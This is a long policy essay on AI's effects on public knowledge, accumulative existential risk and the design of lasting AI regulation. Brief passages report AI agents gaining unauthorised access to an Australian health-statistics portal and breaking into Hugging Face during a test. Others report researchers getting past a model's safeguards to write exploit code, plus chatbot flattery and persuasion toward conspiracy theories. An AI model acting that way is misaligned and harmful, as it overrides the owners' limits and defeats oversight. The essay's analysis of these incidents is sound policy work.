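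They next had a small language model play 100 people discussing four topics from an online debating forum with an AI authority that learned from them. On every topic, opinions bunched near one extreme. Simulated people may be more suggestible than real people, so this shows only that the loop can work.

Evidence from real users is mixed. Researchers analysed a year of conversations from 167,062 people on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. They expected the variety of ideas in what users wrote about morality, politics and religion to drop whenever a newly trained version arrived. It did turn downward after all three updates they could test, but over the whole year it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures fell, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

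What people type is also a poor guide to what they believe, since they may just have found new uses for the chatbot. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and think AI companies could run much better tests by randomly varying what users see. A long interim would allow time for such trials, but the loop would also continue through many more generations of models.

### Where AI improves public judgement

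Some of the best evidence of benefit is that talking with an AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which people often assume are immune to argument. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the AI responded to the specific evidence each person gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average relative to that of people who talked to the AI about something else, and it was no higher two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

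This effect faded less than those in the political experiments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, only 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Perhaps an answer to someone's own reasons is harder to forget than a list of new facts. But language models can also use this technique to talk people into conspiracy theories, as Costello and colleagues reported in 2026. Whether such conversations leave the public better informed depends heavily on who instructs the model.

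Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to AI about ordinary political questions increased people's knowledge as much as searching the internet did. This suggests that many voters who switch from search engines to chatbots won't become worse informed.

AI fact-checking has a less encouraging record. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 people news headlines, some with ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but people became no better overall at telling true from false, partly because they stopped believing true headlines that it had wrongly labelled. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment shows that a mostly accurate checker can still fail to help. The social network X has tried a more cautious approach since 2025. It lets AI programs draft corrections to posts, but shows a correction only if users who usually disagree with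 one another rate it helpful.

AI can also help groups deliberate. In an experiment by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, small groups of British people wrote their views on divisive questions. An AI system then drafted a statement it predicted the whole group would support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But the system didn't check facts, so a group could have agreed on something untrue.

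Better forecasts would help both voters and governments, and AI is improving at them. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected from results on its ForecastBench test that the best models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a margin of error running into early 2028. The forecasting studies published in 2026 give reason for caution about how to use such models. In Spiro's data, the Metaculus crowd's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. The models were old, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the crowd or AI is more accurate today. But the prediction market of ten copies of a model suggests that a government can't make an AI forecaster much more reliable just by running it many times.

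### What a detector can tell

People judge a message partly by its source, so they may want software that identifies AI-written text. How useful that software is depends on what share of the text in circulation is AI-written. Suppose someone runs a detector on 10,000 texts, and it catches 95% of the AI-written ones and passes 95% of the human-written ones.

| | 5% of items synthetic | 50% of items synthetic |
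|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items it flags | 475 | 4,750 |
| Human items it flags by mistake | 475 | 250 |
| Share of alarms that are wrong | 50% | 5% |
| Synthetic items it passes | 25 | 250 |
| Human items it passes | 9,025 | 4,750 |
| Synthetic share of the items it passes | 0.3% | 5% |

When synthetic items are rare, half the detector's alarms are false. A teacher who punished every student whose essay it flagged would punish as many innocent students as guilty ones, and people who see that many false alarms will start to ignore the alarms. When half of all items are synthetic, most alarms are correct, but an item that passes is more likely to be synthetic than when synthetic items were rare. If 90% of items were synthetic, about a third of those that passed would be synthetic.

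The detector is equally accurate in all these cases, but an institution that adopted a sensible rule for using one in 2026 would have to revise it as the mix of human and machine text changed. These figures overstate how well detection works, because anyone who wants to avoid it can rewrite the text until it passes. Even a correct alarm shows only that a machine wrote the text, and what the text says may still be true.

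### Matching remedies to mechanisms

No single remedy deals with all of these problems.

| Remedy | Mechanism it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Persuasion with forged material; part of the feedback loop | True records attached to false claims |
| Proof of personhood | Persuasion through crowds of fake accounts | Chatbots that people choose to consult |
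| Audits for slant and flattery | Dependence on a few models; flattering answers | Private and modified models |
| A choice of several models | Dependence; uniform answers | Errors that the models share |

A camera or editing program can attach a signed provenance record that shows where a file came from and how someone changed it, so people don't have to guess. Many media and technology companies support one standard for these records, Content Credentials. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and some platforms delete it when a user uploads the file. As long as most genuine files have no record, a missing record doesn't prove that a file is fake. Developers could use provenance records to keep AI-written text out of their training data, but the data could still include the opinions of people who had read that text.

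Proof of personhood lets someone show that an account belongs to a real, distinct person without giving a name. One person could no longer pose as ten thousand citizens, but the system can't stop that person from pasting in an AI's words or renting out the credential. Whoever issues the credentials also gains the power to exclude people from public debate, which is a serious danger if governments change several times during the interim.

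Auditors can test a model for political slant by making the same request from opposite sides, such as asking for the best case for a tax cut and then for a tax rise, and comparing the answers. Anthropic published such a test in 2025, but someone outside the company should run it. Equal treatment is the wrong standard when one side's claim is false, and auditors will disagree about which claims are false. A company can change a model's instructions the day after it passes an audit, so audits have to be frequent and unannounced.

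Flattery is easier to measure. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's ratings clearly separated highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. A regulator could also copy Conlon and Schwardmann's method of sending every model the same opening messages. But a target for low flattery alone would reward a model that contradicted everybody. A better audit would measure whether people made better decisions after taking a model's advice, as Conlon and Schwardmann did for tasks with a right answer.

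Using several models reduces error only if they make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, so counting suppliers overstates the variety. If a ministry averages two equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, its expected squared error is about 12% lower than with one forecast alone. If it replaces one of them with an independent forecast whose expected squared error is 50% higher, the reduction is about 38%. The ministry would do better to keep some human analysts who work without AI than to buy a second model, even if the analysts are somewhat less accurate.

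*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) shows in a formal model that writers who share one assistant can converge on a single style, while personalised assistants can keep their styles distinct. But an assistant that adapts to its user's style might also adapt to the user's opinions, so personalisation could make flattery worse.

Developers can also weaken the feedback loop directly by training models to count repeated reports only once. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports simulations in which people repeated what an AI had told them, and models trained this way showed 65–91% less drift and related error. Outside simulations, a model often can't detect that a hundred posts come from one chatbot answer, and provenance records would help it do so.

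All of these remedies depend on someone gathering new facts. A reporter at a council meeting or a statistician surveying households learns things they could not have got from a model. Governments can pay for the statisticians, but reporters are harder to support. A chatbot that summarises their work may take away readers who would have paid for it, and a government that funds them directly gains influence over people who are supposed to check its claims.

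## How the four problems can worsen one another

Misuse, lost work, delegation and damaged public knowledge could aggravate one another in many ways. For example, automation may reduce the tax revenue that governments use to pay statisticians. If the damage compounds, twenty years of separately manageable problems might leave a society unable to survive a shock it would once have recovered from. There is reasonable evidence for some steps in this process and almost none for others.

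### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two hypotheses for how AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. In the decisive hypothesis, superintelligence causes this outcome through an abrupt, large-scale event. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

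In the decisive case, the disruption has one source, reaches nearly every part of society and escalates unchecked. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each do local damage. The damage spreads through connections, such as those between financial markets and the firms that borrow there, and each round leaves society less able to correct the next. The accumulative case differs from gradual disempowerment, which needs no collapse.

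The trigger for a collapse can be fairly small. Kasirzadeh compares the process to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. A blackout that would disrupt a healthy country for a week might bring down a country whose banks, hospitals and public trust were already close to failing.

Ord's definition in *The Precipice* allows for a slow route to catastrophe, but Kasirzadeh quotes a 2020 essay in which Ord treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event. By that wording, only the final collapse would count, and a planner could easily overlook the years that made it possible. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that slow harm may lack a recognisable event for people to focus on.

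The two kinds of risk also overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that vulnerability builds up before sudden failures too. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of stock market value in minutes, before people restored stability.

### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and corporate resistance to taxes has helped block an adequate basic income. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

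Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Distrust from years of disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The story shows how separate weaknesses could hamper a response, but it is less convincing about the trigger and the ending. An attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributed. Kasirzadeh also doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), any argument for existential risk has to explain how the options for recovery become permanently unavailable. The paper separates the probability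 of a catastrophe, p, from the probability of recovering from one, Q:

existential risk through catastrophe = p × (1 − Q)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, p, is 10% and the probability of recovering from one, Q, is 95%. The existential risk is then 0.5%. If twenty years of damage to institutions lowered Q to 80%, the risk would rise to 2% with p unchanged. These numbers are invented, but they show how such damage could raise existential risk even if it never caused a disaster by itself. It would make recovery less likely after any disaster, including one unrelated to AI.

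### From lost jobs to weaker defences

As automation shrinks the wage tax base, revenue may grow more slowly than the economy. If governments respond by underfunding hospital cybersecurity or vaccine stockpiles, attackers will find more targets.

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled the fiscal part of this chain for the European Union, where governments tax labour at about 37% and capital at about 20%. In their main scenario, capital takes over another 5 percentage points of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 points in public services, and the economy grows by about 12%. If public services expand to meet demand, the deficit rises by 0.87 percentage points of value added, a measure of total output. That is about two thirds of the increase in age-related spending that the European Commission projects for 2022 to 2070.

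But total tax receipts still grow in this scenario, though more slowly than the economy. If governments held public services at their present level, the deficit would fall by 1.54 points. Services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit as a share of output, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. A government could therefore afford better defences, but it would have to choose them over doctors and teachers, and voters notice missing doctors and teachers sooner than missing defences.

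The model may be too optimistic because, in it, everyone who loses a job finds another. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that firms ignore the wider loss of consumer demand when they lay off workers. If foreign investors supply all the extra capital, the deficit rises even when public services stay fixed, because income paid abroad escapes some domestic taxes. This is a serious concern for countries that depend on American AI companies.

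Governments could tax AI to recover the revenue, but the tax could reduce output. In a simulation from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a tax on AI cut output to about 78% of its untaxed level once AI suppliers responded to it. Revenue was 5–25% lower than it would have been without that response, but it still rose with the tax rate.

The evidence for a fiscal squeeze is therefore moderate and comes from models. There is much less evidence that a tight budget would lead to weaker defences. Many of these defences cost little compared with pensions or health care, so a government that neglected them would usually be making a political choice.

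### From attacks to surveillance

Attacks can also weaken a society through its government's response. Each attack gives officials a reason to monitor more people and concentrate more power, and the new powers may outlast the danger. Kasirzadeh also describes a loop in which citizens resist surveillance and the state responds with more of it.

Research on terrorism gives this link better historical support than either of the others. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) found that, in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, more terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely, and that governments generally became substantially more repressive after declaring one. *Does Terror Threaten Human Rights?* (2007) found that, across 111 countries, terrorism substantially reduced governments' respect for basic rights, such as freedom from torture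 and political imprisonment. *Autocratization by Decree*, a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is an association, and the crises behind the emergencies may have caused some of the erosion.

It is much less clear that AI misuse would have the same effect, because most of it so far has been theft and intrusion that killed nobody. ASPI's *The NSA sounds the alarm on encryption* (2026) describes a recent case in which a criminal used open-source AI agents to steal the details of more than 737,000 payment cards. In *Experimenting with Threat* (2025), Snider, Hefetz and colleagues showed British participants news reports of attacks on critical infrastructure, and only reports of lethal attacks increased support for surveillance. In *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies* (2024), Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues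 ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel and found that lethality made no difference to support.

Cyberattacks may not destroy trust in government either. In *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti (2024) exposed about 1,800 people in the same three countries to simulated attacks on infrastructure. Trust in the government's ability to protect people did not fall, and in the United States it rose.

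A simulated attack poorly represents twenty years of real ones, and governments can expand surveillance without waiting for public demand. In *Comparing National Trends in Cyber and Surveillance Expansion*, Novo (2026) introduces a series of articles on the growth of government cyber and surveillance powers. Proposed reforms in Germany include powers to hack back at attackers. In *Germany's Proposed Hack-Back Powers and Outsourced Surveillance Are Testing Constitutional Limits*, Ruf (2026) warns that the reforms could let intelligence services watch and act in secret. These proposals may not be a response to AI attacks, however.

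Some responses don't require watching citizens. Britain, for example, plans to ban public bodies from paying ransoms and to make medium and large businesses report attacks, according to ASPI. Elections may also restrain governments, since governments in Bjørnskov and Voigt's data were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year. Written limits look less dependable, because *Much Ado about Nothing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2025) found that terrorist attacks drove governments' responses, rather than legislation or constitutional constraints.

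The link is therefore fairly well supported for deadly terrorism and weakly supported for ordinary cybercrime. An engineered pathogen would probably have effects closer to those of terrorism.

### From damaged knowledge to uncorrected errors

When an organisation's staff miss a mistaken decision, someone outside may still know enough to object. Suppose an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses some claims and its reviewer misses the error. A claimant may ask a chatbot, which answers that the refusal was fair. A reporter or regulator who consults the same model may see no reason to investigate.

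These checks catch more errors when they are independent. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer, a complaints office and a newspaper each catch half of the wrong refusals. If their misses are unrelated, one in eight wrong refusals escapes all three. If they rely on the same model and miss exactly the same refusals, half escape. After several years, staff and customers may come to see the faulty rule as normal.

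Experiments support parts of this chain by showing that people often accept faulty AI answers and that different models tend to share errors. But nobody seems to have tracked real mistakes through an institution to see whether poor public knowledge delayed their correction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* makes a related argument, that repeated reliance on similar recommendations may reinforce a bias across many cases, but it does not measure this effect. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI can erode the local knowledge communities need for resilience. For example, a nurse who knows her patients may immediately spot an absurd recommendation that a distant reviewer would miss.

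This link has the least direct evidence but could do the most harm. People who can't discover their mistakes will also have trouble fixing the tax system or limiting surveillance.

### A toy model of repair

A simple model shows how compounding would work. "Capacity" here means everything a society uses to withstand and repair harm, including money, skilled people and public trust. It starts at 100 and loses 6 points a year. These numbers are only illustrative.

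In one version, people repair 5 a year whatever happens, so capacity falls by 1 a year. In the other, annual repair equals 5% of remaining capacity:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × 1.05 − 6

| Years elapsed | Capacity with constant repair | Capacity with repair at 5% of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 95 | 94 |
| 10 | 90 | 87 |
| 20 | 80 | 67 |

Repair starts at 5 in both versions. In the second, repair falls as capacity falls, while damage stays at 6, so the decline speeds up. Capacity falls by 1 in the first year and by about 2.5 in the twentieth. If nothing else changed, it would reach zero after about 37 years, compared with 100 years under constant repair.

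Early help also does more good when repair depends on capacity. Raising the repair rate from 5% to 6% at the start would hold capacity at 100. After twenty years of decline, it would take a rate of about 9% only to stop the fall. A shock that removed 10 points in year 10 would leave capacity about 16 points lower in year 20 than it would otherwise have been, because society would also lose the repairs those 10 points would have supported.

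The links between the four problems are reasons to think the second version may be closer to reality, since people repair damage with money, political freedom and knowledge. But the two versions differ by only about 3 points after ten years, and no real measure of resilience is likely to be precise enough to distinguish them by then.

### Testing the hypothesis

The accumulative hypothesis, that harms could build up to an irreversible collapse, is hard to falsify. No number of years without a collapse would disprove it, and neither would recoveries, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries within a longer decline. She considers the objection that the process is too complex to predict, and replies that this complexity calls for better monitoring of thresholds and early warning signals. But she leaves locating those thresholds to future research, so monitors would not yet know when to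 issue a warning.

A defender can fairly answer that no one can test the decisive hypothesis before the event either, and that planners often have to act without proof. Researchers can still test the individual links, any of which could prove weak.

A more serious objection is that societies often learn from shocks. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) examined 30,000 years of prehistoric population data and found that populations with frequent disturbances became better at resisting and recovering from later downturns. The comparison has limits, because a population can recover in number while its members lose their freedom, and AI may change faster than prehistoric people's problems did.

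Modern governments can react to an AI incident within months. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health-statistics portal in June 2026. The prime minister disclosed the incident in September, and on 10 November the government published 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour. Their effect will depend more on whether the government carries them out than on how quickly it wrote them.

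In the toy model, even modest learning reverses the result. If experience reduced the annual damage by 2% each year, capacity with proportional repair would fall to about 93 and then recover to 95 after twenty years. Compounding is therefore dangerous only if damage grows faster than people learn to prevent it.

Ecologists have seen both patterns. *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* found that forests with a history of frequent disturbance regrew faster. It also cites research on other systems in which recovery slowed as disturbance increased, a sign of lost resilience. The difference may depend on whether disturbances are natural and spread over long periods or human-made and rapid. Forests are only an analogy, but recovery time is useful to measure in societies too.

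| What to observe | Evidence for compounding | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from similar attacks | Hospitals and firms take longer each time | They recover faster |
| Budgets for defence | Cuts are deepest where wage income has fallen most | Governments find other revenue or protect these budgets |
| Emergency powers | Powers remain after an attack and grow after the next | Legislatures let them expire |
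| Wrong automated decisions | Errors take longer to come to light | Reviewers and outsiders find them as quickly as before |

If the hypothesis is right, the four problems should also worsen together in the same places. If countries often did badly on one problem and well on the others, they would probably be more separate than Kasirzadeh suggests.

Harm can also be severe without being existential. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also shows how connections speed recovery, because scientists and companies in several countries developed and tested vaccines within a year. She allows for a weaker version of her view, in which accumulating harms lead to a catastrophe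 that people could survive. That version is easier to believe and still justifies many of the same precautions.

### What a later transition would inherit

By 2046, twenty years of attacks might have left tested emergency plans and inspectors able to examine AI companies, or might equally have left a powerful surveillance system and courts afraid to question how officials used it. A government with those powers might enforce a limit on AI development very well, but nobody could easily correct it if it set the limit badly or kept the technology for itself.

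Public trust would help in an emergency only if it depended partly on how well officials performed. In Matzkin and colleagues' experiment, American participants trusted their government more after a simulated attack because the attack made them angry. A public that responded this way to a real crisis might support a reckless policy as readily as a careful one. Citizens need to be able to find out when officials have failed and then withdraw their trust.

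Human competence may be the slowest of these to rebuild. If careers last about forty years and people enter work at a steady rate, half the workforce in 2046 will have started during the interim. Those who learned to do difficult work themselves while also using AI might understand its strengths and mistakes better than almost anyone does today. But those who mainly approved its answers would have little experience of judging such work for themselves when they had to decide whether to trust a far more capable system.

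## Rules and institutions that must last twenty years

Inspectors and laws can help with a later transition only if they still work when it comes. For an AI rule to last twenty years, it has to keep working after the models it was written for are obsolete, the officials who first enforced it have left, and the fear that led legislators to pass it has faded.

A lasting regime repeats a cycle in which officials measure what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, set a rule, enforce it, review whether it worked and revise it. Any of these steps can fail while the law remains in place, so a regime can look sound for years after it has stopped doing anything useful.

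### How each step decays

Measurement depends on people who can test new models, and they can usually earn more at the companies that build those models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins regard the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the US government's main source of AI expertise, and think most other agencies badly lack it. If CAISI's best testers left, the law could still require tests, but officials might have to rely on the companies to interpret the results.

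Rules become less effective when their numerical thresholds stop matching the risk. Lawmakers like such thresholds because a company can easily tell whether the law applies to it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the cost of a given capability fell threefold a year, a system as capable as one that cost $1 billion to train would fall below the $100 million threshold in a little over two years. A threshold set in computing operations can miss dangerous models as algorithms improve and cover harmless university projects as chips get cheaper.

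A rule can also have gaps from the start. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The agent was using an unreleased model, and the breach began inside a test, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

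Enforcement needs money every year. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes a bill that House Republicans hope to pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. It would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Each year's funding would be no more than the computing cost of training one model at the threshold in Lieu's bill, and the funding would end about seventeen years before a twenty-year interim did.

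Review and revision are the easiest steps to skip. A company can rewrite a voluntary pledge whenever it becomes inconvenient, but a statute is hard to update because reopening it gives every lobby a chance to weaken the rest. Its supporters may prefer to keep an outdated threshold rather than risk losing a vote.

### Fifteen doublings between reviews

Suppose a law requires a review every T months, and some measure of AI capability doubles every d months. The number of doublings between reviews is:

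n = T / d

Capability grows by a factor of 2 to the power n in that time.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 doublings (2.8 times) | 0.25 doublings (1.2 times) |
| 18 months | 4.5 doublings (23 times) | 0.75 doublings (1.7 times) |
| 5 years | 15 doublings (about 33,000 times) | 2.5 doublings (5.7 times) |

The faster rate is plausible. METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview imply a doubling time of less than four months, though two models are weak evidence of a trend. Fifteen doublings would turn a time horizon of one hour into one of about sixteen working years. Such AI would almost certainly have ended the interim, so a long interim would have to include extended periods of slower growth. Officials won't know in advance which rate they will face.

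No fixed review schedule suits both rates of progress. Reviews every four months would be too frequent if capability doubled every two years, and reviews every five years would be too rare if it doubled every four months. It would be better to tie reviews to measured capability. For example, a law could require a review whenever the chosen measure has doubled twice, and at least every two years. Officials would then review the rules every eight months at the fast rate and every two years at the slow rate. The measure would need replacing from time to time, since a doubling of time horizon may have little to do with the danger from, say, AI-designed pathogens.

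A statute should therefore contain the parts that change slowly, such as its purpose, who is responsible, what companies have to disclose and how they can appeal. The regulator can then set the numbers. The EU's AI Act works partly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can change that figure without a new law. In the United States, Congress would have to grant that power explicitly, because the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024.

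The regulator's discretion also needs limits. The regulator should be able to change the definition of a "powerful model", but not to create new duties for those it covers. It should have to publish its reasons for each change, and the legislature should be able to overrule it.

AI also advances during the delay before a law takes effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. By then, at the fast rate, the models they applied to would be about 23 times as capable as the ones Congress had debated.

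### Eighteen days in June

When the American government responded to Claude Mythos in 2026, it had to act without a working cycle. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the framework, developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The signed order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

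Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement by another route. On 9 June Anthropic had released a new model in two versions, Mythos 5 for a small group of security partners and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, for everyone. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users, including the Americans the order did not cover. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that its other models stayed available.

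In a letter seen by Reuters (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The company also says that CAISI's researchers, who tested the safeguards, agreed they were extremely strong.

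*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. On 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW also gives these dates. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, as well as staff and computing power for testing.

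Officials could defend the order. They received a warning, acted within days, got a fix and then reversed themselves, all faster than most regulation moves. A government that had waited for a settled procedure might have done nothing. But the order also cut off the security partners who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws, and its legal basis might not hold up next time. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never claimed that giving someone access to a model was an export. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to grant that power, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. One customer with staff in Canada sued.

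The longer-term damage may be to companies' trust in the government. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a company that discovers a dangerous biological capability in its next model might now hesitate to tell the government, because it can't predict the response. Officials would then regulate whatever they happened to notice and miss what companies had hidden.

The voluntary framework has not made the process much more predictable. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished it by the deadline of 1 August but would not disclose what it contained. It was still secret in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that some secrecy is reasonable but points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds,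 such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. The public threshold lets a company work out whether a rule applies to it. Publishing the framework's threshold would also let outsiders notice when it had gone out of date, which they cannot do now.

### A delay, a rewrite and a start date

Even with a full statute, the EU had trouble keeping to its own schedule. Under the AI Act, duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for credit, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028.

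There was a good reason for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and it makes little sense to punish companies for failing to meet unfinished standards. But companies that had prepared on time gained nothing by spending the money early, and waiting turned out to be the better choice. More companies will probably wait next time, which will make another delay harder to refuse.

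In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, a promise nobody else could enforce. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, but anyone could have foreseen this when Anthropic first made the pledge, and a promise kept only while it is easy to keep adds little safety. Anthropic concluded in June, after its dispute with the government, that rules for frontier developers should be in law and apply equally to all of them, and the evidence of its own policy supports that conclusion.

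Illinois law requires independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. The lead time is useful because few auditors know how to examine a frontier model and somebody has to write the standards. It also gives opponents time to stop the audits before they begin. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have barred states from imposing new duties on audits. By December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised it to preserve stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues found that the other two serious frontier bills would not override them either. Illinois's audits therefore looked more likely to go ahead than they had in the summer, but they still depended on what Congress passed.

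### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* offers the most direct answer to how governments can avoid acting too early or too late. They assume that transformative AI might arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably exceed its risks, that nobody knows how it will arrive or how best to govern it, that it will eventually need some governance, and that competent institutions take a long time to build. They conclude that governments should prepare now to regulate but put off most regulation.

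They reject two simpler approaches. Leaving AI to the market ignores the competitive pressure on companies to spend too little on safety, especially where outsiders would bear the harm. Strict precaution starts from ignorance about the danger, so it gives officials little idea of what to restrict, and it could drive development to countries with less oversight.

Their alternative relies mostly on information and skill. Companies would report on their models, and employees could report dangers to the government without risking their jobs. Allied governments would share what they learned. Regulators could test models before release and update legal definitions without waiting for a legislature. Governments would publish standards for protecting model weights from theft.

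The proposal suits a long interim better than its first assumption implies. If transformative AI didn't arrive within ten years, governments would still need people who could test a model for hacking skills or investigate an AI failure at a hospital. Such staff are useful in nearly every future, unlike a treaty or a shutdown order, which would help in only a few.

Winter and Bullock are less convincing on costs. They expect negligible burdens on companies, but their list includes mandatory testing before release, which could hold up a product worth billions. They also argue that with stakes as high as those of the Industrial Revolution, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth paying for. That would justify nearly every proposal, so it doesn't help a ministry choose among them. The argument would also become less persuasive each year that nothing dramatic happened.

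Keeping an option open also means maintaining the skills to use it. Testers who spent ten years waiting for a dangerous model could lose their skill, much as clerks do when they stop deciding claims. One remedy is to give them ordinary work in the meantime, such as checking the AI systems that tax offices and hospitals buy. This would keep them in practice and give legislators visible results for the money.

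### Why emergency powers are tempting

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, blame decades of added procedures and veto points for the US government's difficulty in building resilience. An executive order needs only the president's signature, so emergency powers look more attractive when it is hard to act through ordinary procedures.

They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June directive did all three. Officials feared future misuse, the directive restricted a company and its customers, and Commerce used a letter instead of a published rule.

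Kapoor and Narayanan expect such powers to grow and ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. Their history also includes a case in which a slow legislature improved a bad bill. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized posting any bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

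The SAFE AI Act would repeat the pattern they describe. The commerce secretary would gain the power to halt models by emergency order almost at once, but most of the standards and evaluators needed to judge whether to halt one would arrive 18 months later.

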